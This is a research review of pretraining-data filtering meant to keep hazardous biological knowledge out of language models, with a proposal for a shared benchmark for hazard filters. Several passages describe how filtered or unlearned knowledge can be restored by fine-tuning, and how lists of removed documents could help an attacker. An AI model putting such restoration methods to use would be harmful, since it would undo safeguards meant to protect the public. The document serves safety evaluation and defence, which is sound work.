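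The chosen filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). The team calls this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model lost 2.9 of those points. Scores on general exams, prose and code did not fall significantly. Neither did scores on the *near-domain test*, which used school and college questions in chemistry and biology to measure harmless knowledge close to the hazardous subject. Filtering too aggressively lowered scores on this test most. The 33% figure may slightly overstate the filter's effect because it comes from one of several thresholds the team tried.

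The team drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples. The post gives the model's size only as "medium" and does not state the number of training tokens or the share of documents removed, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment from this description.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A harmless news article may contain one sentence of medical detail. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two approaches on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small learn too little about real weapons for a filter to have a measurable effect, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as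 a stand-in for the hazard and biology as the near-domain test.

The researchers tested two kinds of token filter for medical content. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. To identify medical tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into interpretable features, and marked the tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole dataset.

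Experiments with 521-million-parameter models varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. When token filtering and document filtering worsened the prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened the prediction of biology text less. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the compute to predict medical text as well as a model trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 to do as well as one trained with token removal.

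The second figure, a factor of 7,000, is approximate because it probably comes from extending the unfiltered models' curve beyond the measured range. The largest model in the series used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. The effects on exam scores were less dramatic. Both kinds of filter reduced the 1.8-billion-parameter models to about chance on two medical exams, and token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

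*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Glarou and Jaggi used the same dataset and stand-in hazard, and reimplemented both kinds of filter as baselines for their own method. Their document filter removed 20% of all tokens, and their token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows the rise in loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

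| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Token filtering raised the loss on both medicine and biology about twice as much as the other filter did. With either filter, the loss on medicine rose three to four times as much as the loss on biology, so in these figures token filtering looks stronger but no more selective. Rathi and Radford compared the filters at many thresholds and measured how well models predicted ordinary text. Glarou and Jaggi chose their token filter's threshold to match the general loss of their own method, which alternates normal training on filtered data with steps that make the model worse at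 medical text. Their results therefore don't refute Rathi and Radford's, but they do show that the advantage of one filter over another can depend on the threshold and the test.

Rathi and Radford also tested how much labelling errors matter by flipping labels at random. When the classifier was accurate, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text and lowers performance in all areas.

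Filters can also have side effects that knowledge tests miss. When the researchers trained chat models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones, the model with document filtering refused both at similar rates. The model with token removal learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model.

### Removing data whose category is known

Two other studies avoid classification errors by removing data that already carry a label. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They were testing a way to store each subject in a separate part of the network that a developer can switch off, and used models trained on filtered data as the standard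 to match. Their measure was

compute ratio = training steps the unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss / all of the unfiltered model's training steps

A ratio of 1 means filtering made no difference. In compute-optimal models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the effect of filtering on the removed subjects grew with model size, while its effect on other subjects stayed small.

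Even perfect labels don't remove everything, as an earlier test on children's stories showed. The team left out all stories in one category, but the filtered model still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on that category because it had learned a lot from the remaining stories. The same presumably happens with virology, since ordinary web pages also contain information about viruses. Filtering was also much less effective when only some of the data had labels.

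The other study concerns protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared four filters, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Every model, whatever its size or filter, trained for 150,000 steps on about 315 billion tokens, which makes this one of the cleanest fixed-recipe comparisons of hazard filters so far.

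One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. The filter's effect on viral proteins was statistically significant only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters, so a test on smaller models alone would have suggested that filtering had no effect.

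The effect also varied widely between viruses, which the average does not show. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one virus family accounted for about 78% of the damage to viral sequence prediction. On the mutation test, the model's score fell by 0.342 for that family but by only 0.018 for another, so the filter would have done almost nothing for a developer most worried about the second family. Maiwald and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less in computing time.

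### When a filter is judged by its own labels

Every filter looks perfect when judged by its own labels, because it removes exactly what it flags. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading this can be for image generators. They used LlavaGuard, a safety classifier, to label 7.94 million training images for nudity, violence, hate and similar content, and it flagged 1.2% of them. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on versions of the dataset with different shares of flagged images, and had each trained model produce 10,000 pictures. Nine-tenths of the prompts were attempts to get unsafe content.

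| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% flagged | 26.4% |
| 5% flagged | 25.5% |
| 1.2% flagged (the original data) | 20.6% |
| None flagged by LlavaGuard | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged by LlavaGuard | 23.1% |

The first five datasets consist of images that other AI models had generated. Removing every flagged image lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by only four points from the original level. (On harmless prompts, it was about 1% for every model.)

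Unsafe training images that the filter missed explain little of the unsafe output that remained. Only 1.0% of the remaining images were judged unsafe by a majority of the other three classifiers, and removing every image that any of the four flagged still left a rate of 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model can combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. Part of the problem also comes from the generator's text encoder, which had been trained earlier on other data. Replacing it with one designed for safety reduced the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

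The choice of judge also affects the trained model's score. For the model trained on images that LlavaGuard classified as safe, the four classifiers' estimates of unsafe outputs ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. All four rated this model safer than the one trained on the original data. Independent judges may therefore rank two filters in the same order even when their estimates of the remaining risk differ.

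O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist text filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, but most of the test documents came from the collection that supplied the blocklist terms, or were rewritten versions of documents in that collection. The filter could miss hazardous text more often when it is written in another style.

There is some reason to expect filtering to leave less behind for dangerous knowledge than for unsafe images. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without such documents. The near-chance results they report when each answer is scored separately fit this explanation, but a test of known facts can't measure whether a more capable model could work out the missing ones.

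Filtering had almost no effect on image quality. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, the filtered model scored 28.1 and the model trained on the original data scored 27.9. Fine-tuning on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe raised the filtered model's rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 25.3%. It still produced fewer unsafe outputs than models trained on more unsafe images, but its lead over the model whose training data contained 9.6% flagged images shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

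The experiment also varied the share of unsafe images while keeping their number fixed. With the same 96,000 flagged images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe after training on the full dataset, compared with 26.2% after training on a dataset of one million images. Two filters that miss the same number of unsafe images could therefore leave different levels of risk if one also discards far more harmless data.

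### Which results can be compared across studies

The table uses the largest models in each study. A dash means that no release is recorded here.

| Study | Pool | Largest model | Training length | Filters compared | Hazard test | General or near-domain test | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | DCLM-Baseline, deduplicated, plus a final mixture | 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion tokens | 4 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU and three others; biology | Models, code, training data |
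| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic's own | "Medium" | Not stated | 3 | WMDP | MMLU, code, prose, mathematics; chemistry and biology | – |
| Rathi and Radford | FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | About 36 billion tokens | 3 | Medical text and exams | Biology, other subjects | Code |
| Glarou and Jaggi | FineWeb-Edu | 1.03 billion | About 21 billion tokens | 2 | Medical text and exams | Biology, other subjects | Code |
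| Roland and colleagues | Web text, papers and code | 5 billion | About 20 tokens per parameter | 1, applied to four subjects | Loss on each removed subject | Loss on the other data | – |
| Maiwald and colleagues | UniRef50 proteins | 3 billion | 315 billion tokens | 4 | Viral proteins | Other proteins | – |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Generated images; real images in one test | 3.6 billion | 25.6 million samples for the 1.2-billion model | 2 | Unsafe pictures | Image quality | Models, outputs, labels (restricted access) |

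In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien calls Anthropic's results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. They are similar in the direction of the effect, since both teams lowered hazard scores without much damage to general capabilities.

The sizes of the reductions are not comparable, so they don't show which filter is better. By Anthropic's measure, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the full WMDP-Bio test (accuracy fell from 52.8% to 39.9%), compared with 33% in Anthropic's study. But the two tests cover different hazards, Anthropic's unfiltered model had much less knowledge to begin with, and the two filters may have removed very different shares of the data.

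Results from different teams may not be comparable even when their models share a dataset. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 44.9% on MMLU, while a DCLM model of the same size, trained on DCLM-Baseline for half as many tokens, scored about 51%. The two teams used different learning rates, final training stages and testing procedures. A gap of about six points from such causes is as large as some of the effects of filtering on the hazard test.

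The two FineWeb-Edu studies come closest to a direct comparison, because they share a dataset, a stand-in hazard and several tests. But they use different classifiers, thresholds and optimizers, so their results can't be ranked together.

There is better evidence that the effect grows with model size, since three teams found this with different data and different filtering methods. All three measured performance relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, so their trends are easier to compare than their raw scores. In the image generators, however, tripling the model's size barely changed the rate of unsafe outputs, with or without filtering.

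How far the trend continues is unknown. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses, which would make filtering less effective again at larger sizes.

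## Whether a shared benchmark for hazard filters could work

Searches of arXiv, where most machine-learning papers first appear, found no shared benchmark for hazard filters. Li and colleagues name safety, fairness and multilingual text as directions in which others could extend DCLM. The closest thing to such a benchmark is Glarou and Jaggi's partial replication of Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a third team has nowhere to submit a filter and get a comparable score.

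Much of DCLM's design would carry over, including the shared pool, the frozen recipe and the fixed number of training tokens. Organisers would also train an unfiltered reference model, which some real projects lack. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out some viral genomes, and other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without filtering.

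The score, the size of the models and the openness of the data would all have to change.

### Two scores instead of one

DCLM ranks datasets by how much a model learns from them. A hazard filter should remove dangerous knowledge and keep everything else, so a benchmark would need to score it on both. The ranking would then depend heavily on how the organisers combine the two scores. Suppose, for example, that a pool has 100 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous.

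| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents caught | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless documents wrongly removed | 1% | 0.05% |
| Hazardous documents left | 500 | 2,000 |
| Harmless documents lost | about 1,000,000 | about 50,000 |

Several reasonable rules give different winners.

| Scoring rule | Filter A | Filter B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest hazardous documents left | 500 | 2,000 | A |
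| Share of hazardous removed × share of harmless kept | 0.94 | 0.80 | A |
| F1 score | 0.02 | 0.24 | B |
| Fewest hazardous left, losing at most 0.5% of harmless | over the limit | 2,000 | B |

Organisers could instead add up the two kinds of error, giving more weight to missed hazardous documents. Filter A then wins only if missing one hazardous document is worse than losing about 630 harmless ones (950,000 / 1,500). No experiment can settle whether it is. Many people would give up 630 harmless documents to keep out one with instructions for spreading a pandemic virus, but few would do so for a milder hazard.

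Document counts are also a rough guide to what a model learns. The 500 documents that filter A misses might mention a pathogen in passing, or they might include a review article with most of the dangerous facts. A fixed-recipe benchmark gets around this by testing the trained model. If h is accuracy on a hazard test, k is accuracy on a near-domain test and c is the score from guessing, the two results could be

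hazard removed = (h_unfiltered − h_filtered) / (h_unfiltered − c)

harmless kept = (k_filtered − c) / (k_unfiltered − c)

General accuracy would probably not distinguish the two filters. If 2 million of the harmless documents are about ordinary biology, and all the wrongly removed documents are among them, filter A would remove half of the pool's ordinary biology and filter B would remove 2.5%. If A's model then lost 10 points on each of two biology subjects in MMLU, a near-domain test would show the full 10-point drop, but the model's average over all 57 MMLU subjects would fall by only 0.35 points (20 / 57), which could easily be noise.

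Glarou and Jaggi's largest models show a similar pattern. Document filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 0.03 for general exam questions and by 0.44 for biology questions. The filtered model was slightly better than the unfiltered one on ordinary web text that had passed the filter.

The near-domain test would need harmless questions from inside the hazardous subjects, written by experts. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology for theirs. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the hazard test, and they also excluded both from their measure of non-biological knowledge. A filter that removed harmless knowledge about vaccines might therefore barely lower a model's scores on either test. Yet filters are most likely to make mistakes in fields like virology, because hazardous and harmless knowledge there share vocabulary, concepts and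 causal structure, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out.

### A minimum score or a trade-off curve

A benchmark could rank entries by how much hazardous knowledge they remove, counting only those that keep a minimum amount of harmless knowledge. A 2025 contest in *machine unlearning*, making a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch, shows why a minimum is necessary and how it can fall short. Teams had to make language models forget some documents and remember others, and the final score was the average of three results (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 4*).

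| Team | Forgetting the right documents | Hiding that they were in training | MMLU accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |

SHA256 had a higher average score than AILS-NTUA, but its model's accuracy on MMLU had fallen almost to the level of guessing. The organisers required an accuracy of at least 0.371, three-quarters of the original model's 0.494, so they disqualified the team, which made AILS-NTUA the winner. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own account, suggests that the method overfitted to the hidden final dataset, which was about twice as large as the public one.

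The minimum was looser than "three-quarters" suggests. Since guessing scores 0.25, an entry could lose half of the original model's lead over guessing and still qualify. Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect from the spread of scores that teams tuned their methods to stop before they fell below the minimum. Teams entering a hazard benchmark would probably do the same, submitting filters that remove as much harmless text as the rules allow.

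A trade-off curve avoids choosing one limit. Most filters give each document a score and remove those above a threshold, so filters A and B could be the same classifier with two different thresholds, and ranking them would not show which method is better. Rathi and Radford used such curves to compare token and document filters, plotting medical loss against biology loss at many thresholds. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, that method is better however much someone values harmless knowledge. If the curves cross, the benchmark can show which method is better for strict filtering and which for light filtering.

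A curve suits developers with different needs. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes keyword lists of increasing strictness, applied to a collection of coronavirus papers, and recommends choosing a level by how much lost coverage is acceptable. But each point on the curve requires training another model, so a contest with five thresholds per method would take about five times as much compute as a contest with one. A compromise is to train at two or three thresholds and estimate how much harmless knowledge each method keeps when it removes, say, 80% of the hazardous knowledge.

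### How large the models must be

If training on unfiltered data gives a model almost no knowledge of a hazard, a filter has almost nothing to reduce. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models long enough to reach 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, but no longer, and used the rest of their computing budget to compare filters.

A weak reference model also makes the results noisier. On the robust WMDP-Bio questions, one of their filters removed 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points from the limited number of questions alone. If the unfiltered model had scored 28% instead of 43% and the filter had removed the same share of its lead, the standard error would have been nearly 60 points, and almost any two filters would have been statistically indistinguishable.

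Even in medicine, the smaller models were too weak for multiple-choice exams to show whether filtering worked. Rathi and Radford instead measured those models' loss on held-out articles from PubMed for medicine, bioRxiv for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers for other subjects. Models with 1.8 billion parameters also did poorly when trained on ordinary web pages, so the researchers switched to educational pages.

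Loss on held-out text gives a signal at any model size, but it has three weaknesses as a contest score. It can rise because the style of the articles is unfamiliar, even if the model has learned the facts. Rathi and Radford warn that the measure favours loss masking, which acts on that loss directly. And for a real hazard, the organisers would need to test on dangerous articles that they could not publish.

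Whole-answer scoring is closer to a test of knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering raised the loss on correct medical answers about as much in the smallest models as in the largest, so a small model is enough to detect the effect of a filter in medicine. That may not hold for every hazard, since a similar measure in *DataDecide* worked for programming but not for mathematics.

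*DataDecide* measures the total probability that a model gives to all the answers, right and wrong, and suggests that this may reflect how much the model has read about a subject. A filter could therefore raise the loss on correct answers just by making the subject's vocabulary unfamiliar. Organisers could check for this by also measuring whether the model still gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones.

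The benchmark would need a higher minimum scale for tests that only larger models can pass. The table estimates the H100 hours needed for a contest between ten filters, including the training of one unfiltered model. The last row assumes that a 550-billion-token run would proceed at the same speed as runs at DCLM's largest scale.

| Scale | One model | Ten filters, one threshold each | Ten filters, five thresholds each |
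|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM 400M-1x | 26 | 290 | 1,300 |
| DCLM 1B-1x | 240 | 2,600 | 12,000 |
| DCLM 7B-1x | 3,700 | 41,000 | 189,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 14,500 | 160,000 | 740,000 |

These figures don't include repeated runs, which may not always be necessary. When Friedrich and colleagues retrained some of their image generators with a different random seed, the rates of unsafe outputs changed by at most 0.4 points, while filtering had lowered the rate by about four points. But that experiment compared filtering with no filtering, and the difference between two good filters would be much smaller.

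Organisers could reduce the compute needed per entry by training one shared model for 500 billion tokens on heavily filtered text, then letting each competitor filter only the science-rich final 50 billion tokens. Each entry would then take about 1,300 H100 hours instead of 14,500. However, this would test filters on only one kind of text, and someone would first have to check that it ranks them in the same order as full training runs do.

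### What a list of removed documents gives away

If a hazard benchmark published a DataComp-style list of what each competitor had kept, anyone with the pool could work out what each had removed. DCLM's quality filters partly hide this, since they discard most of the pool for many reasons. But a clean comparison of hazard filters would start from text that had already passed a quality filter, so everything missing from an entry would be text the hazard filter had flagged.

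The more precise a filter is, the more its list of removed documents helps an attacker. In the invented example, one document in 10,000 is hazardous. Among the documents that filter A removes, about one in 106 is hazardous, and among those that filter B removes, about one in seven. Comparing the lists makes the search easier. If the two filters made their mistakes independently, 7,600 of the 8,100 documents on both lists would be hazardous. Real filters make many of the same mistakes, so the true proportion would be lower, but a leaderboard might have dozens of lists to compare.

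All these documents are already on the public web, which limits the extra harm, but finding them takes work. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good data could become the main obstacle for someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge to a filtered model by fine-tuning it. They note that WMDP, whose contents are meant to be fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to create. A public list of removed documents would spare an attacker much of that work. A published classifier poses some of the same risk, because anyone can run it over Common Crawl and keep what it flags.

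#### Harmless stand-ins

The simplest solution is to filter a subject that isn't dangerous. If medicine stood in for the hazard and biology served as the near-domain subject, organisers could publish the pool, the removed documents, the filters and the tests. Small models could also learn enough medicine for filtering to affect their performance.

Using medicine as a stand-in for a hazard makes the benchmark less realistic. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed a fifth of all tokens, whereas real hazards probably occupy a tiny share of the web. Separating medicine from biology may also be easier than separating dangerous virology from vaccine research. A narrower stand-in would be more realistic. Organisers could, for example, treat one group of rare diseases as the hazard and the rest of medicine as the near-domain subject, though small models might then learn too little about the diseases.

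#### Planted facts

A benchmark could also use an invented hazard. For the 2025 unlearning contest, Ramakrishna and colleagues had a language model write 393 short stories and a set of biographies of people who don't exist, with fake addresses and social security numbers from a range that is never issued. They used invented text because real information tends to appear in many places. For example, a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books may still have learned about them from Wikipedia.

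A hazard benchmark could plant documents about a fictional toxin in the pool. The organisers would know which documents a filter should remove and could be sure that the model had no other source for the answers. Both advantages would also make the test less realistic. A capable model might work out a missing fact about a real pathogen from related science, but it couldn't do that for a fictional toxin. Competitors might also learn to recognise the style of the planted text. Anthropic found that the classifier that did best on synthetic examples was worse at filtering real documents than a lower-scoring one, which suggests that success on planted text could be misleading.

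#### Closed evaluation

Organisers could keep the real hazardous documents private and ask competitors to submit their filters as programs. A server would run each filter on the private pool, train a model on the result and return only the scores. Unlearning contests already work this way. In the 2025 contest, the organisers kept the final data private partly because a team that had it could simply have retrained a model on the documents to be remembered.

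The largest precedent is the NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition, named after the conference that hosted it. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report that 1,121 teams took part without seeing the data or the models. Their programs had to make a model that estimates people's ages from photographs forget about 2% of its training images. The organisers ran each program 512 times and compared the results with 512 models trained from scratch without those images. For every forgotten image, they tried many simple ways of telling the two groups of models apart and kept the most successful. From its two error rates, FPR and FNR, they calculated

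ε = max { log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

where δ is a small allowance for error. If an attack does no better than guessing, both error rates are 50% and ε is about 0. If both are 10%, ε is about 2.2. An image earned half as many points for each step of 0.5 in ε. The final score was

average points × (accuracy on kept images / retrained models' accuracy) × (accuracy on test images / retrained models' accuracy)

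Multiplying the forgetting score by accuracy, instead of averaging the two, makes it harder for an entry to make up for a ruined model. One team's method, which pruned 99% of the model's weights, had the best forgetting score of the leading methods but also lost the most in the adjustment for accuracy.

A hazard benchmark would be simpler than an unlearning contest in one respect. Unlearning methods try to imitate a model that never saw the data, so the organisers have to check for traces. A filtered model is trained without the data the filter removes, so they wouldn't need that check. But unlearning contests give each program the exact data to forget, whereas the task in a hazard benchmark would be to find those data.

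Closed evaluation moves work from competitors to organisers. If 24 teams entered, as in the 2025 contest, and each submitted five filters, training would take about 3,100 H100 hours at DCLM's smallest scale and 444,000 at 7B-1x. Running the filters also takes compute. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. Organisers may have manual work too. Ramakrishna and colleagues had to modify almost every submitted program to make it run on their machines, and a bug ruined one team's result on the larger model.

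Outsiders would also have to trust scores they couldn't check. Only the organisers could see which harmless documents a filter had removed, so competitors would learn little from their mistakes.

#### Vetted access

Letting approved researchers see the data would solve that last problem. Researchers already have to apply for access to the biology papers behind WMDP. Vetting would probably exclude many of the independent entrants that DataComp and DCLM were designed to attract, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. Vetting also protects the data only until one approved person leaks it, and a leak can't be undone.

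A public contest with a stand-in subject could select promising methods, and a closed server could then test the best few on real hazards.

### Fitting the test and restoring the knowledge

A competitor who knows the hazard questions can remove just the documents that answer them, producing a filter that scores well but leaves related hazardous material in the data. This can happen without intent to cheat, as with O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a filter could still be tailored to the subjects they cover. WMDP-Bio has six categories, including dual-use virology, reverse genetics and viral vectors. Organisers could describe the hazard in general terms, give examples from some categories and score the filters on the others.

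Multiple-choice scores can also change for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, which should have taught them nothing useful, yet the filtered models' scores on the hazard tests often rose. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. A near-domain test in the same format would help reveal such effects, because general skill at multiple-choice tests should affect both scores.

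A test taken right after training also can't show how easily someone could restore the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi measured how easily it could be restored by fine-tuning models on PubMed articles until the models predicted such articles as well as the one trained on unfiltered data. Two of the methods they tested go beyond filtering. RMU, an unlearning method, scrambles a finished model's internal response to medical text. DETER, their own method, repeatedly makes the model worse at medical text during pretraining. The table gives results for models with 1.03 billion parameters.

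| Method | Rise in loss on medical answers | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filter | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filter with DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU looks best before fine-tuning, but its effect disappears almost as quickly as the plain document filter's. The two plain filters keep the same ranking after fine-tuning here, but other filters might not.

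The number of tokens needed to restore what a filter removed depends heavily on what counts as restored. Here, 100,000 tokens were enough to undo the document filter, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on 305 million. The subjects, models, filters and tests all differ, and learning to predict medical prose is probably much easier than learning the facts needed to answer exam questions. A benchmark would have to fix one definition of restoration, preferably based on exam questions.

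However, the organisers should not fix the attacker's settings. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that restored each model fastest, and the NeurIPS organisers kept the strongest attack for each image. A real attacker would also try several settings, so a filter that resists only one offers little protection. Testing several settings would add little compute, since O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two processors.

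O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the relevant passage. A benchmark could report results for this attack separately, because no data filter can stop a model from using information in its prompt.

### The case for and against

The best reason to build a shared benchmark is that developers already use hazard filters without public evidence about which ones work. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how they did it, how much they removed or how they evaluated the result. A contest between ten filters on a stand-in subject would take under 300 H100 hours at DCLM's smallest scale, which a university group could afford. It would at least show which methods of building a filter remove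 the largest amount of harmless text.

The most serious objection is that an affordable benchmark might rank filters in the wrong order for real hazards. A medical filter can't be used against biological weapons, so only the method of building it would carry over, and methods don't always transfer. Triantafillou and colleagues applied the leading unlearning methods to a second dataset, of handwritten characters, with little or no retuning, and only some still beat older methods.

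Researchers could test this objection. A group with access to hazardous data could use ten methods from a stand-in contest to build real hazard filters, train large models on the filtered data and compare the methods' ranking with their ranking in the contest. This would take roughly 160,000 H100 hours, about a fifth as many as *DataDecide*. Until someone does it, a high rank in a stand-in contest would be weak evidence about real hazards.

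Others might object that a fixed recipe excludes the strongest protections. DETER could not enter because it changes the training procedure. Neither could *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful text and which O'Brien and colleagues found worked best when combined with filtering. But in both cases, the researchers applied the extra protection on top of a filter, so better filters would still be useful, as long as nobody mistakes the benchmark's winner for the safest model.

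There is also no agreed definition of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the question by adopting WMDP's definition, and acknowledged that real developers would have to deal with borderline cases. A popular benchmark could lead all developers to design their filters around one group's definition. Separate scores for each subject would let developers ignore the parts they disagree with, although an overall ranking would still need a weight for each subject.

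Finally, a method that removes knowledge of weapons can also remove knowledge of a massacre or a banned political party. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) makes this argument about pretraining filters and adds that someone who filters public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A contest that produces popular datasets, as DCLM did, would carry this second risk, but clearly documenting which subjects were removed would reduce it. The risk of censorship is harder to address. Censors can already filter by keyword, and a near-domain test would expose a crude filter by showing how much other knowledge it removes. But the same test would help a careful censor build a filter that removes only its target, which users would be less likely to notice.
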